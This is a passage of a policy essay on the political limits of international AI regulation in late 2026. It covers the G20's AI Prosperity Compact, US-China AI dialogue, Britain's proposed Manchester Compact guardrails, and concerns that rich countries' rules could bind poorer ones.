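### Political limits in December 2026

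When European ports began joint inspections in 1982, they enforced safety treaties that governments had already negotiated. AI has no comparable international standards, so a country that wanted to refuse foreign AI would have to apply its own.

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes an international regulator. By the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa, it had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", according to the Deccan Herald, while India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI. In September 2026 the G20 members endorsed an American alternative, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026). The accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) rely on voluntary support from companies and research institutions. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that members preferred existing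 regulators to new ones but still disagreed about oversight and safety.

China and Russia supported the framework too, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). That same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI. If a certification system denied chips to countries that failed a safety standard, China would probably see it as the existing chip controls under a new name.

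The United States and China have at least begun to talk. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. An incident channel would let each side warn the other about a dangerous model, which requires much less trust than letting inspectors in.

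American states could set conditions for access to their own markets, and California's is large enough to matter to any developer. But Congress can override state laws, and few state AI bills become law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count showing that 42 states introduced such bills in 2025 and that fewer than 10% of the tracked bills passed into law.

Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails on 30 November 2026: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets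 in Miami.

The announcement doesn't say what would happen to a country or company that ignored the guardrails. The guardrails could still give AI the common standard it lacks, and members could later enforce it by controlling access to their markets. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is seeking this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so for now Britain has no dedicated law to apply to foreign developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China.

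A smaller group of countries could start without the United States or China. The Paris agreement began with 14 countries, and Trager and colleagues suggest that aligned states could form a club, which would be quicker to set up and whose members would share information more readily. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports growing interest in cooperation among middle powers. This smaller club could still control access to its own customers, but it would have much less control over chips and cloud computing. The countries it left out would also be less likely to see it as legitimate.

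A serious accident could change what governments will accept, as the *Amoco Cadiz* spill did for shipping. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, considers how a crisis could lead to global coordination. Governments that had already agreed on standards would be better able to act quickly after a crisis.

### Would rich countries be legislating for everyone else?

Only a few governments have markets so large that foreign companies will change their products to keep access. Hacker and colleagues call these governments "regulatory oligarchs". If they decide which countries qualify for AI trade and chips, a poorer country may have to adopt rules it had little part in writing. It may also have to pay for a regulator it can barely afford, or lose access to technology its hospitals and schools need.

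The rules could also protect the rich countries' own companies. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges governments to take Anthropic's safety warnings seriously without letting them become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. A standard that only companies with large compliance departments could meet would have that effect even if nobody intended it.

Trager and colleagues try to reduce these problems by giving countries without leading developers seats on the IAIO's board, helping them build regulators and sharing safe AI technology with them. They also consider reserving seats for the most advanced AI states, which might otherwise refuse to join. Poorer countries would then have a voice, but the most advanced states would be guaranteed a say in what counts as safe.

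A country has a good claim to set conditions for AI that affects its own residents, as a port does for ships that could sink off its coast. Its claim is weaker if it refuses to import a car that passes every safety test on the grounds that a programmer abroad used an uncertified AI model. Import rules limited to risks that reach the importing country would be easier to defend, and probably easier to reconcile with trade law, but they would put less pressure on havens.

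The choice of forum also matters. Britain plans to negotiate the Manchester Compact in the G20, where most countries have no seat of their own, although the EU and the African Union represent many of them.
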